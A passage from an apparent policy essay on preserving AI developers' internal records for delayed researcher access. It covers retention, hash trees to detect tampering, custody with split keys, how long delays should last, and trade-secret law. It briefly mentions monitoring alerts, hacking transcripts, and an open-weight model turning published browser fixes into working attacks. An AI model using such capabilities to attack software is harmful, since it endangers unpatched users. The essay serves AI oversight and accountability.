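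| Capabilities | Training log: original measurements and settings, including those of abandoned runs | 10 years | Why engineers restarted or stopped a run; what the code names mean |
| Usage | Dated list of the model's uses inside the company | 10 years | What the model had permission to do, and for how long it worked unsupervised |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring alerts, the note on the software flaw, and staff responses to each | 10 years | What the monitor could and could not see; whether the flaw still exists |
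| Governance | Launch minutes, and staff messages exported with sender, time, edits and attachments | 10 years | Who held which job, and who had the power to delay the launch |
| Governance | Safety report, with and without redactions | 10 years | The reason for each redaction |

The ten-year period is based on the length of the delay, any review or appeal over what stays closed, and the time scholars need to study the records. A three-year delay, a year of review and five years of research add up to nine years. If developers had to keep records for only five years, they could delete a file a year after scholars first saw it. The law should also forbid deletion while a request or appeal is pending, or companies would gain by dragging out disputes.

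The column on context is needed because records of this kind are hard to understand without help. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, who could question OpenAI's staff weeks after the event, at first misread a name in the messages. A scholar in 2036 may have nobody to ask, so somebody at the company should write the glossary and the list of job titles within a month or so of the launch.

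The developer should also keep a catalogue of every model and training run. Charnock and colleagues considered asking companies how many models they were running internally at any one time and for how long, but gave this question lower priority than questions about how companies use and monitor those models. The question deserves higher priority for an archive, because a scholar who does not know that a model existed cannot notice that its file is missing.

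There should be a limit on which staff messages must be kept, because the Enron emails showed how much private life such a collection contains. One option is to keep everything in the channels set up for the model, from the start of training until 90 days after release, along with direct messages about the launch between the people who decided on it. This would miss some conversations, but it would not require a company to archive all its employees' personal messages for a decade.

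Text is cheap to store. If each of the roughly 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts were a million words long, together they would fill about 8 gigabytes. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $2 a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of screening them for release. A company therefore cannot plausibly cite storage costs as a reason to delete transcripts, though it could cite legal risk.

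### User conversations and the *New York Times* case

The schedule leaves out user conversations because a duty to keep them could harm many people who have nothing to do with a launch decision, as a copyright case against OpenAI shows.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, because they might contain evidence of copying. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, but the order required it to keep those chats. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts but not the versions for large companies and universities.

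OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached a deal. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

The two sides then argued over what the newspaper's lawyers could read. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and supply only the relevant conversations. It said that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

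The judges had sensible reasons, since a party to a lawsuit should not destroy possible evidence. The lawyers also had to keep the sample confidential. But the users had no real say, and removing names and addresses does little to protect someone who has described an unusual illness or a quarrel with a named employer. A law that required companies to store all conversations for ten years would create a huge collection of private information that courts, police and thieves would want. It would also conflict with European data protection law, which gives people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions that include archiving in the public interest.

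Researchers can learn a lot from far fewer conversations. Suppose that 1% of chats ask for medical advice and a company keeps a random sample of n = 10,000. The standard error of the estimated share p is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate would usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. A sample of this size, from users who had agreed to take part, would answer most questions about common uses. It would almost certainly miss a use that occurs once in a million chats. For rare and dangerous uses, the developer could keep the conversations that its staff had already put in an incident file, with identifying details removed where possible. A delayed-access law should probably go no further than that.

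### Proving that a record has not changed

Even if a record is kept, someone could secretly edit it before researchers gain access. METR has already found altered transcripts while examining AI developers' records. Cryptography offers a cheap way to detect such changes without revealing the records early.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of the launch minutes in March 2026, a scholar who receives the minutes in 2029 can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches.

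Publishing a separate hash for every record would be clumsy, so computer scientists combine the hashes in a tree, a structure Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s. The developer hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair, which halves the number of hashes. For two records a and b and a hash function H, the pair's hash is H(H(a) ‖ H(b)), where ‖ means placing one string after the other. The developer repeats the pairing and hashing until a single top hash remains. Changing any record would change the top hash.

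The developer then places the top hash on a dated public record, for example by sending it to a regulator and several libraries or printing it in a newspaper. The company Surety has published hashes in the classified pages of the *New York Times* since 1995, so that anyone trying to backdate a document would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries across the world.

Suppose that the developer has a million records and the minutes are one of them. A scholar can check the minutes without seeing any of the other 999,999:

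1. The scholar calculates the hash of the minutes.
2. The developer supplies the hash of the neighbouring record. The scholar joins the two and hashes them.
3. The developer supplies the hash of the neighbouring pair, and the scholar joins and hashes again, continuing up the tree.
4. The scholar compares the final result with the top hash from 2026.

Each step doubles the number of records covered. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, twenty steps are enough for a million records. The developer has to supply 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A billion records would take 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

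An outsider could work out the contents of a very short record from its hash. If the record is a test score between 0 and 100, for example, they could hash all 101 possibilities and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random number to each record before hashing it and store the number with the record. It should also hash long documents paragraph by paragraph. With a single hash for the whole document, a redacted copy would not match the deposit, and a scholar could not tell a lawful redaction from a rewritten sentence. If the developer later has to erase somebody's personal data, it can delete that record and its random number but keep the hash, and the rest of the tree can still be verified.

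A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the deposit, but not that the record was true. If the product chief rewrote the minutes on Tuesday and the company deposited the hash on Wednesday, the false minutes would match it. Frequent, automatic deposits would leave less time to falsify records. With a deposit every night, someone would have to falsify the minutes on the day of the meeting, before anyone knew whether the launch would go wrong.

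A match also does not prove that the set is complete. A developer could leave an embarrassing transcript out of the tree, and the remaining records would still match the top hash. Numbering records in sequence as the software creates them would help, because a missing test 412 would leave a visible gap. Copies held by outsiders, such as evaluators or cloud providers, would help more, though neither measure would reveal a decision that nobody wrote down.

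### Who should hold the records

A hash cannot restore a lost file, so somebody has to store the originals. The simplest choice is to leave them with the developer, which already has the security, the search tools and staff who understand the records. But the developer may also have the strongest reason to get rid of them, and it may go bankrupt or merge with a rival.

Every few months, an inspector could ask the developer for 100 records chosen at random from the catalogue. If 5% of the records had vanished, the chance of finding at least one gap would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If the only missing record were one set of launch minutes in a catalogue of a million, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. Random checks would catch careless storage and mass deletion but not the removal of one damaging document. The inspector should also ask for every set of launch minutes, since even a large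 developer will have few of them.

An outside archive, such as a national archive or the university library that holds the tobacco papers, avoids this conflict of interest. But an archive with the training logs of several AI developers would be an attractive target for spies, and few libraries could defend it.

A court may also override a promise to keep a deposit closed. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them secret until the speakers died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed the interviews on behalf of the British police, and a US appeals court eventually ordered the college to hand over 11 of them. A law on AI records would need to specify when, if ever, a court could open a deposit early.

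Encrypted deposit with split keys is meant to combine the strengths of both. The developer encrypts the records and gives them to an archive, which cannot read them. The developer then divides the key among several holders, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. For example, the holders might be the developer, a regulator, a national archive and two universities, and any three of the five could open the files together.

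The method hides the key s in a curve, f(x) = s + ax + bx², where a and b are random numbers. Each holder receives one point on the curve. Three points are enough to work out the whole curve, including s. Two points fit a different curve for every possible value of s, so two holders together would learn nothing about it. The real calculation uses whole numbers and remainders after division by a large prime. The developer alone could not block the opening, because the other four holders would still have more than the three points needed.

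If three of the five key holders lost their shares over ten years, nobody could open the files again. Encrypted files also cannot be searched, so the catalogue would have to stay unencrypted. Archivists cannot tell an encrypted training log from encrypted nonsense, so an independent auditor would have to read a sample before encryption and confirm that it matched the deposited hashes.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness | Best suited to |
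|---|---|---|---|
| Company custody | Cheap, with search tools and expert staff | The developer can lose or delete records | Bulky logs and data |
| Outside archive | Survives the company's collapse or change of mind | Holds readable secrets that others may steal or subpoena | Minutes, safety reports, catalogues |
| Encrypted deposit with split keys | Neither the archive nor the developer controls access alone | Lost keys; nobody can check the contents without opening them | Sensitive transcripts and selected training records |

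A law could use all three. For the launch file, the developer would keep the full training log, an archive would hold the minutes and the catalogue from the start, and the hacking transcripts would go into an encrypted deposit. The minutes are the smallest of these records and the easiest to lose on purpose, so if a legislature could require only one outside copy, it should be of the minutes.

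## Setting the length of the delay

The ten-year retention period suggested above assumed that records would open after three years, but the three-year delay was a placeholder. A good delay is long enough that release does little harm and short enough that the findings can still inform decisions. Harm and usefulness both decline as a record ages, so the right delay depends on how fast each declines. Nobody seems to have measured either rate for an AI developer's records, but a simple model helps to show what to look for.

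### How a secret loses value

Suppose that a secret loses half its remaining value to competitors every h months. After t months it is worth 2^(−t/h) of its original value, so it falls to a share r of that value after

t = h × log₂(1/r) months.

The logarithm counts the halvings needed. Getting down to 10% takes about 3.3 of them.

| Half-life (h) | Months to 25% | Months to 10% | Months to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
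| 4 months | 8 | 13 | 27 |
| 8 months | 16 | 27 | 53 |
| 12 months | 24 | 40 | 80 |

These half-lives are illustrative, and the acceptable share is a political choice. Insisting on 1% instead of 10% doubles the wait.

The usefulness of the records also declines over time. Suppose that immediate release would do eight times as much harm as good, and that the harm halves every 6 months while the usefulness halves every 24. If usefulness starts at 1, then after t months it is 2^(−t/24) and the harm is 8 × 2^(−t/6). The two are equal at 24 months. The net benefit of release peaks at 40 months and then shrinks, because the findings keep losing usefulness when there is hardly any harm left to avoid by waiting.

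If a record's usefulness fell as fast as its harm, the harm would always be eight times as large as the usefulness, and waiting would achieve nothing. Delayed access therefore makes sense only for records that stay useful longer than they stay harmful.

Some secrets, such as the launch file's planned release date and its note on the software flaw, do not lose their value gradually. The formula suits the training tricks best. Three kinds of measurement from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of the tricks' half-life.

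### How fast rivals catch up

To estimate how long competitors take to match a leading model, researchers usually compare closed models, which people can use only on their developers' terms, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap was six months.

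The measured gap also depends on the benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 of them, put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched those released almost seven months earlier. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result, from October, that puts the gap at 6 to 7 months.

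If these gaps of 4 to 10 months were half-lives, a secret would take 13 to 33 months to fall to 10% of its value. But the gaps measure how long a rival takes to get a similar result, which it may do without learning the leader's method, for example by training on the leading model's answers. That method could then still save the rival a lot of money. Epoch AI adds that leading companies do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger.

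The hacking figures are more directly relevant to the launch file. If anyone can download an equally capable model within a year, old transcripts of the March model's general hacking technique would add little to what attackers can do. However, AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open models will match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

### How long companies stay ahead of the public

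Developers use new models internally before they release them, and the length of that head start is another clue to how long the delay should be. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders describe two long head starts at OpenAI, which finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. They thought competition had since shortened such head starts.

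The gap between internal and public models may be growing again. Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's newly published charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scores well above the best one Anthropic sells. The essay *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will lag internal ones by three to six months.

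A model's release date is weak evidence of when a secret about it no longer needs protecting. The date depends on safety tests, government reviews and business plans, and customers can use the model without learning its training settings.

Buck and Anders also tried to estimate how useful inside information is as a whole. Buck's median guess was that working at a leading company is about as helpful as knowing everything that well-connected outsiders will know 2.5 months later. Some company staff gave similar answers. But Buck was thinking of a safety researcher who already hears plenty of gossip, and a rival engineer with the whole training log might gain much more.

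### How fast training methods improve

A training method also loses value when better ones replace it. Researchers estimate how quickly this happens from how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same performance.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. Epoch AI found that it halves about every 8 months. Amodei guessed at a fourfold improvement each year, which means halving every 6 months. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from the falling price of running open models, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and estimated an improvement of about threefold a year, or a halving every 7.5 months.

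The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much faster rate. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, which is close to the situation a competitor would face. Two ways of averaging the data give halving times of 2 and 2.9 months, with wide uncertainty.

If the value of a training trick halves every 2 to 8 months, it falls to 10% of its original level in 7 to 27 months. This range is probably too short for the most important secrets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress it measured to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and developers still build on it. If Google had kept it secret, a three-year delay would have been far too short to protect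 its value. Improvements can also add up, so a rival may still gain from an old trick it never learned, even when newer ones exist.

The average also hides differences between kinds of record. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If this holds for large models, a rival may learn more from a developer's data records than from the settings in its training log. Data records should therefore not automatically get a shorter delay. They may not need a longer one either, because datasets that improve this quickly also go out of date quickly.

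### Figures that companies publish without a delay

Some internal figures are apparently safe to publish at once. When OpenAI released its pretraining losses in November, it acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Microsoft then published a figure for one of its models. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while noting that companies rarely share such data.

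*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on thezvi, argues that OpenAI's release of its perplexity numbers shows that they cannot be very sensitive. That seems right for the numbers alone. They show how well a model predicts text but little about how the company achieved it, and they may not reflect a major advance. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a competitor with only the loss figures would not have known how OpenAI made o3.

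The training log could be split accordingly. Summary measurements could open on release day, while settings, data mixtures and engineers' fixes wait.

### Delays in other fields

Other institutions have chosen very different periods because they protect different things.

| Records | Delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US patent applications | 18 months from the earliest filing date | Tells other inventors what is coming, while giving applicants time to withdraw |
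| Transcripts of US Federal Reserve policy meetings | About 5 years | Protects frank debate and market-sensitive information |
| Some US presidential records | Up to 12 years after the president leaves office | Lets advisers speak candidly |
| US census returns | 72 years | Protects people's privacy for roughly a lifetime |

The 18-month delay before patent applications are published is a poor precedent for AI secrets, even though patent applications and training logs both concern technology. A successful applicant gets a monopoly that can last until 20 years after filing, so early publication does the applicant little harm. A developer whose training log opened to researchers after 18 months would get nothing in return.

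The Federal Reserve is a better comparison for the launch minutes. It publishes a summary of each policy meeting after three weeks and keeps the transcript closed for about five years. Most of the market-sensitive content is out of date long before then, so much of the wait is for the speakers' benefit, though they may still speak more carefully because of the transcripts. An AI developer could publish a short account of the launch decision within weeks that includes the objections but not the names of the people who raised them.

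A delay alone cannot protect user conversations, because any delay long enough for privacy, such as the 72 years for census records, would make the records useless for studying AI companies. The 20- and 25-year delays for government archives are also too long.

### Dates, triggers and stages

A fixed date is the simplest rule. Researchers and reviewers can plan for it, and a company cannot delay an awkward release until a busy news day. It also avoids arguments about timing. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz suggested on thezvi that securities law might prevent it from publishing its loss figures before 14 December. It published them ten days before that date, but a listed company could plausibly use securities law as an excuse to keep records closed. A legal duty to open them on a known date would make this excuse much harder to use.

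A single date will be too late for some records and too early for others. A trigger instead opens records after an event that ends the harm from disclosing them, such as the retirement of a model or the repair of a flaw. But the developer may control that event. If a training log opened only when the developer retired the model, the developer could keep one copy running for a single customer and call the model active. A rule should therefore open commercial records at the trigger or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

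The choice of event matters more for security flaws, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. The note in the launch file should therefore stay closed until most users have installed the fix, not just until it is published. A set date would be dangerous because some owners never update their software.

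Staged opening admits a small group first and larger ones later. Charnock and colleagues suggest a simple version, in which auditors are told before the public. Restricting who can read the records reduces the harm, so the first stage can come sooner. If a secure reading room cut the expected harm to an eighth, it would reduce harm as much as waiting three half-lives, which is 24 months if the half-life is 8 months. Nobody knows whether a reading room is that effective, and one careless researcher could undo the benefit. Stages also create more work, because reviewers may have to check the same record twice.

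A short first delay can be especially useful for checking public claims. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. The planning documents would be of little use to a competitor once the run had begun, so researchers could check them a few months later without much risk.

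### Delays for the launch file

The table combines these methods for the March 2026 launch. "Approved researchers" would work in a secure reading room. For simplicity, all the periods start on release day. They are judgements, because the measurements above are too rough to give exact dates.

| Item | Approved researchers | Other scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test scores and scoring rules | 6 months | 1 year |
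| Launch minutes and related staff messages | 1 year | 3 years |
| Hacking transcripts | 18 months | 3 years, without any flaw that is still dangerous |
| Training log: summary measurements | Release day | Release day |
| Training log: settings and engineers' fixes | 2 years | 4 years |
| Note on the software flaw | Once most users have the fix | Same |

The developer can give researchers the test scores early because competitors can test the public model themselves. A short delay gives the developer time to fix the safeguard weaknesses that the scores reveal.

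The minutes need little commercial protection after the release, but people in the meeting might mention plans for the next model, and most of those plans should be obsolete after a year. The longer wait for other scholars protects the head of testing and the product chief, who may still work together. Embarrassment to the company is not a reason to wait. The longer wait is three years, rather than the Federal Reserve's five, because the findings go out of date faster. A company could ask the review board to hide the names of junior staff for longer.

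An 18-month delay for the transcripts is well over twice as long as the largest recent lag AISI measured between open and closed models in hacking ability. By then the general hacking techniques should be widely available, though a reviewer would still have to remove details of particular security flaws.

The training settings have the longest fixed delay because leaking them would help rivals most. If their value halves every 8 months, about 13% of it will remain after two years and less than 2% after four. If it halves every 12 months, 25% will remain after two years and about 6% after four. A two-year wait is therefore acceptable only with a working reading room, and the developer should be able to ask for more time for a method it still uses.

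### Is two years already too long?

Researchers who opened two-year-old records in late 2026 would be reading about models that companies had long since surpassed. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. That is a difference of 29 points, while the average gap between open and closed models was only 8. But under a two-year rule, researchers would also wait until the summer of 2028 for OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident.

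The harm from waiting may also be growing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dates a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining progress to February 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI thinks a burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

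The faster AI improves, the further behind a fixed delay leaves outsiders. *Model access for third-parties* describes a speculative scenario for February 2029 in which the best internal model makes software research 84 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it 9 times as fast. The scenario is about access to models, but the same logic applies to records. Buck and Anders worry that the public might get a say only after companies and governments have made irreversible decisions.

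Whether faster progress calls for a shorter delay depends on how quickly the secrets become less harmful to release. In the earlier example, where harm halved every 6 months and usefulness every 24, release was most beneficial at 40 months. If progress made both decline twice as fast, the best time would be 20 months. But if only usefulness declined twice as fast, the best time would be 48 months, and the benefit would be 87% smaller, leaving delayed access close to worthless as a guide to new decisions.

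The evidence is mixed on which case is more likely. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap between open and closed models grew slightly, from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking ability shrank. Buck and Anders think the leading company could pull ahead if its own AI speeds up its research, and would then be under less pressure to release its models. In that case, its secrets would last longer at the time when outsiders most needed to know about them.

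Supporters of longer delays can reply that records have other uses for which a delay matters less. Historians have no deadline, and court cases move slowly, as the *New York Times* case against OpenAI shows. Courts can order disclosure themselves, though, so delayed access would mainly help people who did not yet know that they had a case. Tobacco companies' internal papers also helped to shape new laws long after they were written.

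The strongest part of this reply concerns rules for later models. Companies' habits probably change more slowly than their technology. If the product chief overruled the head of testing in March 2026, the same people may still be running launches in 2029, and a regulator would want to know how often such overrulings happened. Buck and Anders think it is important to know how a company's staff react to evidence of misalignment, but hard to judge from outside. The minutes would help outsiders judge this even if the March model were obsolete, while its test scores would not.

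None of this helps if the most important decisions come in 2027 or 2028. Governments would then have to rely on embedded evaluators, reports to regulators and the earliest stages of access. A law could at least avoid making today's guesses about the right delays permanent. Each year, the review board could compare the delays with new measurements and shorten them for whole classes of records. Any extension would need a separate decision about a particular record.

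## Protecting trade secrets

When a record reaches its opening date, a developer that wants to keep it closed will probably argue that it contains a trade secret. Sometimes this will be true. But the legal definition covers a large part of what an AI company writes down, and AI transparency laws have mostly let companies judge their own claims.

### What counts as a trade secret

US law has two main tests for a trade secret. The owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must be commercially valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot easily work it out by legitimate means. The owner does not have to register anything. Protection lasts as long as the information stays secret and valuable, whereas a patent expires after about 20 years.

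Model weights and unpublished algorithms are clear examples of trade secrets. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists many other things that could qualify, including training data, computing power, research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is working on a particular AI capability can be a trade secret if the developer keeps it quiet and a rival would gain from knowing.

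Records of failures, including abandoned runs, can also be trade secrets, because a rival who reads them can avoid paying for the same mistakes. If the developer in the launch-file example spent $2 million discovering that a certain setting makes training unstable, a competitor who read this in the training log would save the $2 million. Safety researchers would particularly want to see the records of abandoned runs.

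The case for keeping the minutes of the launch meeting secret is weaker. A rival learns nothing about building a model from reading that the head of testing wanted two more weeks. The company could still argue that the minutes reveal its testing schedule and how it responds to competitors, and business strategy can be a trade secret. Hattingh points out that such arguments often go untested unless somebody challenges them in court, so a company has good reason to make them. Companies in other industries have claimed secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures, and software that US courts used in sentencing.

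### How exceptions can empty a transparency law

Hattingh examined AI bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. All four would have required developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but would have let them redact trade secrets.

Even an honest developer could withhold a lot under these bills. Hattingh imagines a company that invents a very efficient safety test, which any competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. The company could legally redact the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. A less honest developer could redact information that was merely awkward, because it could nearly always argue that the information was a trade secret.

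The checks in the bills were weak. Developers had to describe and justify their redactions, but there was no standard for judging the justifications. Officials in three of the states were allowed but not required to request the unredacted text, and the bills did not explain what they could do with it. Michigan and Illinois also required a yearly audit. Hattingh doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer would want to dispute trade secret claims or know how to do so.

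Hattingh proposes two changes. A developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. The state attorney general would receive every redaction with its justification and could contest it after giving the developer a chance to suggest another way to inform the public.

An expiry date on redactions would serve part of the same purpose as the public-interest rule. An unjustified redaction would hide information for a few years instead of permanently, and a company would know that somebody would eventually compare the redacted text with the reason it gave. An expiry date could not replace the rule, though, because it would not reveal the risks of a model on sale today.

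### The case against disclosure

Developers' main objection is that disclosure rewards competitors who did none of the work. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument in a lawsuit over a California law on training data. According to a news report reposted on SoylentNews, xAI claimed that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI "would almost certainly acquire that dataset". xAI said it would do the same to OpenAI. It also said even the size of its datasets would help rivals work out what they lacked.

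Companies plausibly have good reason to keep their lists of datasets secret, given Patel and Han's finding that better data improved small models more than better recipes did. A company has less reason to spend heavily on finding good data if its rivals can copy the list for nothing. But this argument supports secrecy only while the list is useful, and a competitor gains little from a list of datasets that everyone has since replaced.

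Another objection is that disclosure rules burden startups most, because large companies already have lawyers and compliance staff. Perault makes this argument in *AI Model Facts* on behalf of the venture capital firm a16z. The firm invests in startups and so has an interest in this view, but the concern about paperwork is fair for any procedure that tests secrecy claims. A delayed-access law could reasonably exempt small developers, whose launch decisions matter less to the public.

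### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

The US Constitution also limits what a legislature can force a company to reveal. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading case on how this applies to trade secrets.

To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. In 1978 Congress changed the law to let the EPA show most such data to the public and use one company's data when considering a competitor's application. Monsanto sued, and the trial judge agreed that the new rules gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense".

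The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. It then considered whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that EPA would keep its data secret. The answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
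| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the disclosure of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA could not disclose data that the company had marked, and EPA accepted, as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could disclose most safety data | No |

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data and thought publishing them would also be a taking. The rest of the Court reasoned that pesticides had long worried the public, so a company should have expected that Congress might one day want the data made public.

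The Court left EPA free to disclose the data, including the data from 1972 to 1978. It held that the trial judge was wrong to block the law because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government afterwards. It also left Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needs. So under *Monsanto*, the Fifth Amendment can require the government to pay compensation for some disclosures, but it does not forbid them.

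### Old and new AI records

If Congress passed a delayed-access law in 2027, a developer training a model in 2028 would know that the log would open in a few years. The developer would be in a similar position to a pesticide company after 1978, and its claim for compensation would probably be weak.

The comparison is imperfect because Monsanto gave up its data in exchange for a registration it needed to sell the pesticide, and AI developers need no such licence in the United States. A court might not accept that the government can demand property in exchange for permission to sell an ordinary product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to a scheme that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop, noting that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

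*Horne* distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a model that can find flaws in server software is closer to a pesticide. But the case also suggests that a disclosure law is safest from legal challenge when the records it opens are about a hazard, so it would be easier to justify opening test results and incident files than the training data mix. Hattingh suggests that offering developers something in return, such as registration or protection from some lawsuits, would also strengthen such a law. A government contract could serve the same purpose.

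Records filed before a delayed-access law passes are harder to open. California law exempts the risk summaries that developers file there from public records requests, with no end date. This exemption is much like the promise of confidentiality Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978, so if a later law opened the summaries, the government would probably have to pay for any trade secrets in them.

*Monsanto* does not clearly cover records like the March 2026 training log, which the developer never gave to a government. The developer had no promise of secrecy, but it also had not handed the log to officials who might later decide to disclose it. A court could well find that it had a stronger expectation of secrecy than Monsanto had in 1971. A cautious legislature would apply its law only to records made after the law passed, and would accept that records from the present period will stay closed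 unless companies volunteer them or the government pays for them.

One drawback of waiting is that each year without a law adds another year of records that companies made without notice that they might be disclosed. Hattingh adds that laws protecting trade secrets without qualification lead companies to expect such protection, and judges may later treat that expectation as reasonable.

The delay should make claims smaller, because compensation normally depends on what the property is worth when the government takes it. At the half-lives of 8 to 12 months used earlier, the methods in a training log would keep only about 2% to 6% of their value after four years. But a method the company still uses could be worth nearly as much as ever.

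Restricting who reads the log should help too. The Court explained in *Monsanto* that owners lose a trade secret when they reveal it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The company can keep its trade secret if approved researchers sign an enforceable promise of confidentiality and read the log in a secure room. It may still worry that a researcher will later join a rival. Developers had the same worry when they negotiated with evaluators.

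### The tobacco ingredients case

A developer's lawyers would probably cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) first. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand, and allowed the state to publish a list if this "could reduce risks to public health". The federal appeals court for the region struck the law down as an unconstitutional taking.

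Massachusetts had never promised the companies secrecy, but as Hattingh explains, the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. An AI developer could make the same argument about training methods, which no US government has forced a company to publish in detail. If a court accepted that argument, a legislature could not rely on the absence of a promise.

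*Reilly* binds federal courts only in four New England states and Puerto Rico, while most large AI developers are in California. The Massachusetts law also let officials publish a cigarette recipe immediately, on fairly weak grounds, even though a recipe can stay valuable for decades. A law that delayed access for several years and required a separate review of each claimed secret would take much less from the companies. Still, a judge who found *Reilly* persuasive might block such a law before any records were opened.

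### Free speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment raises a separate problem, because it restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Under the usual test for commercial disclosures, as Perault summarises it, the government can generally require a company to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if this is not unduly burdensome. Other compelled statements face a stricter test.

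The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has ruled against requirements in two California laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a rule that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, because the rule forced businesses to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report on how they moderate controversial content. Perault argues that AI laws that make developers speculate about future risks would fail for the same reason, and notes that the *NetChoice* ruling applied even to reports that only the government would see.

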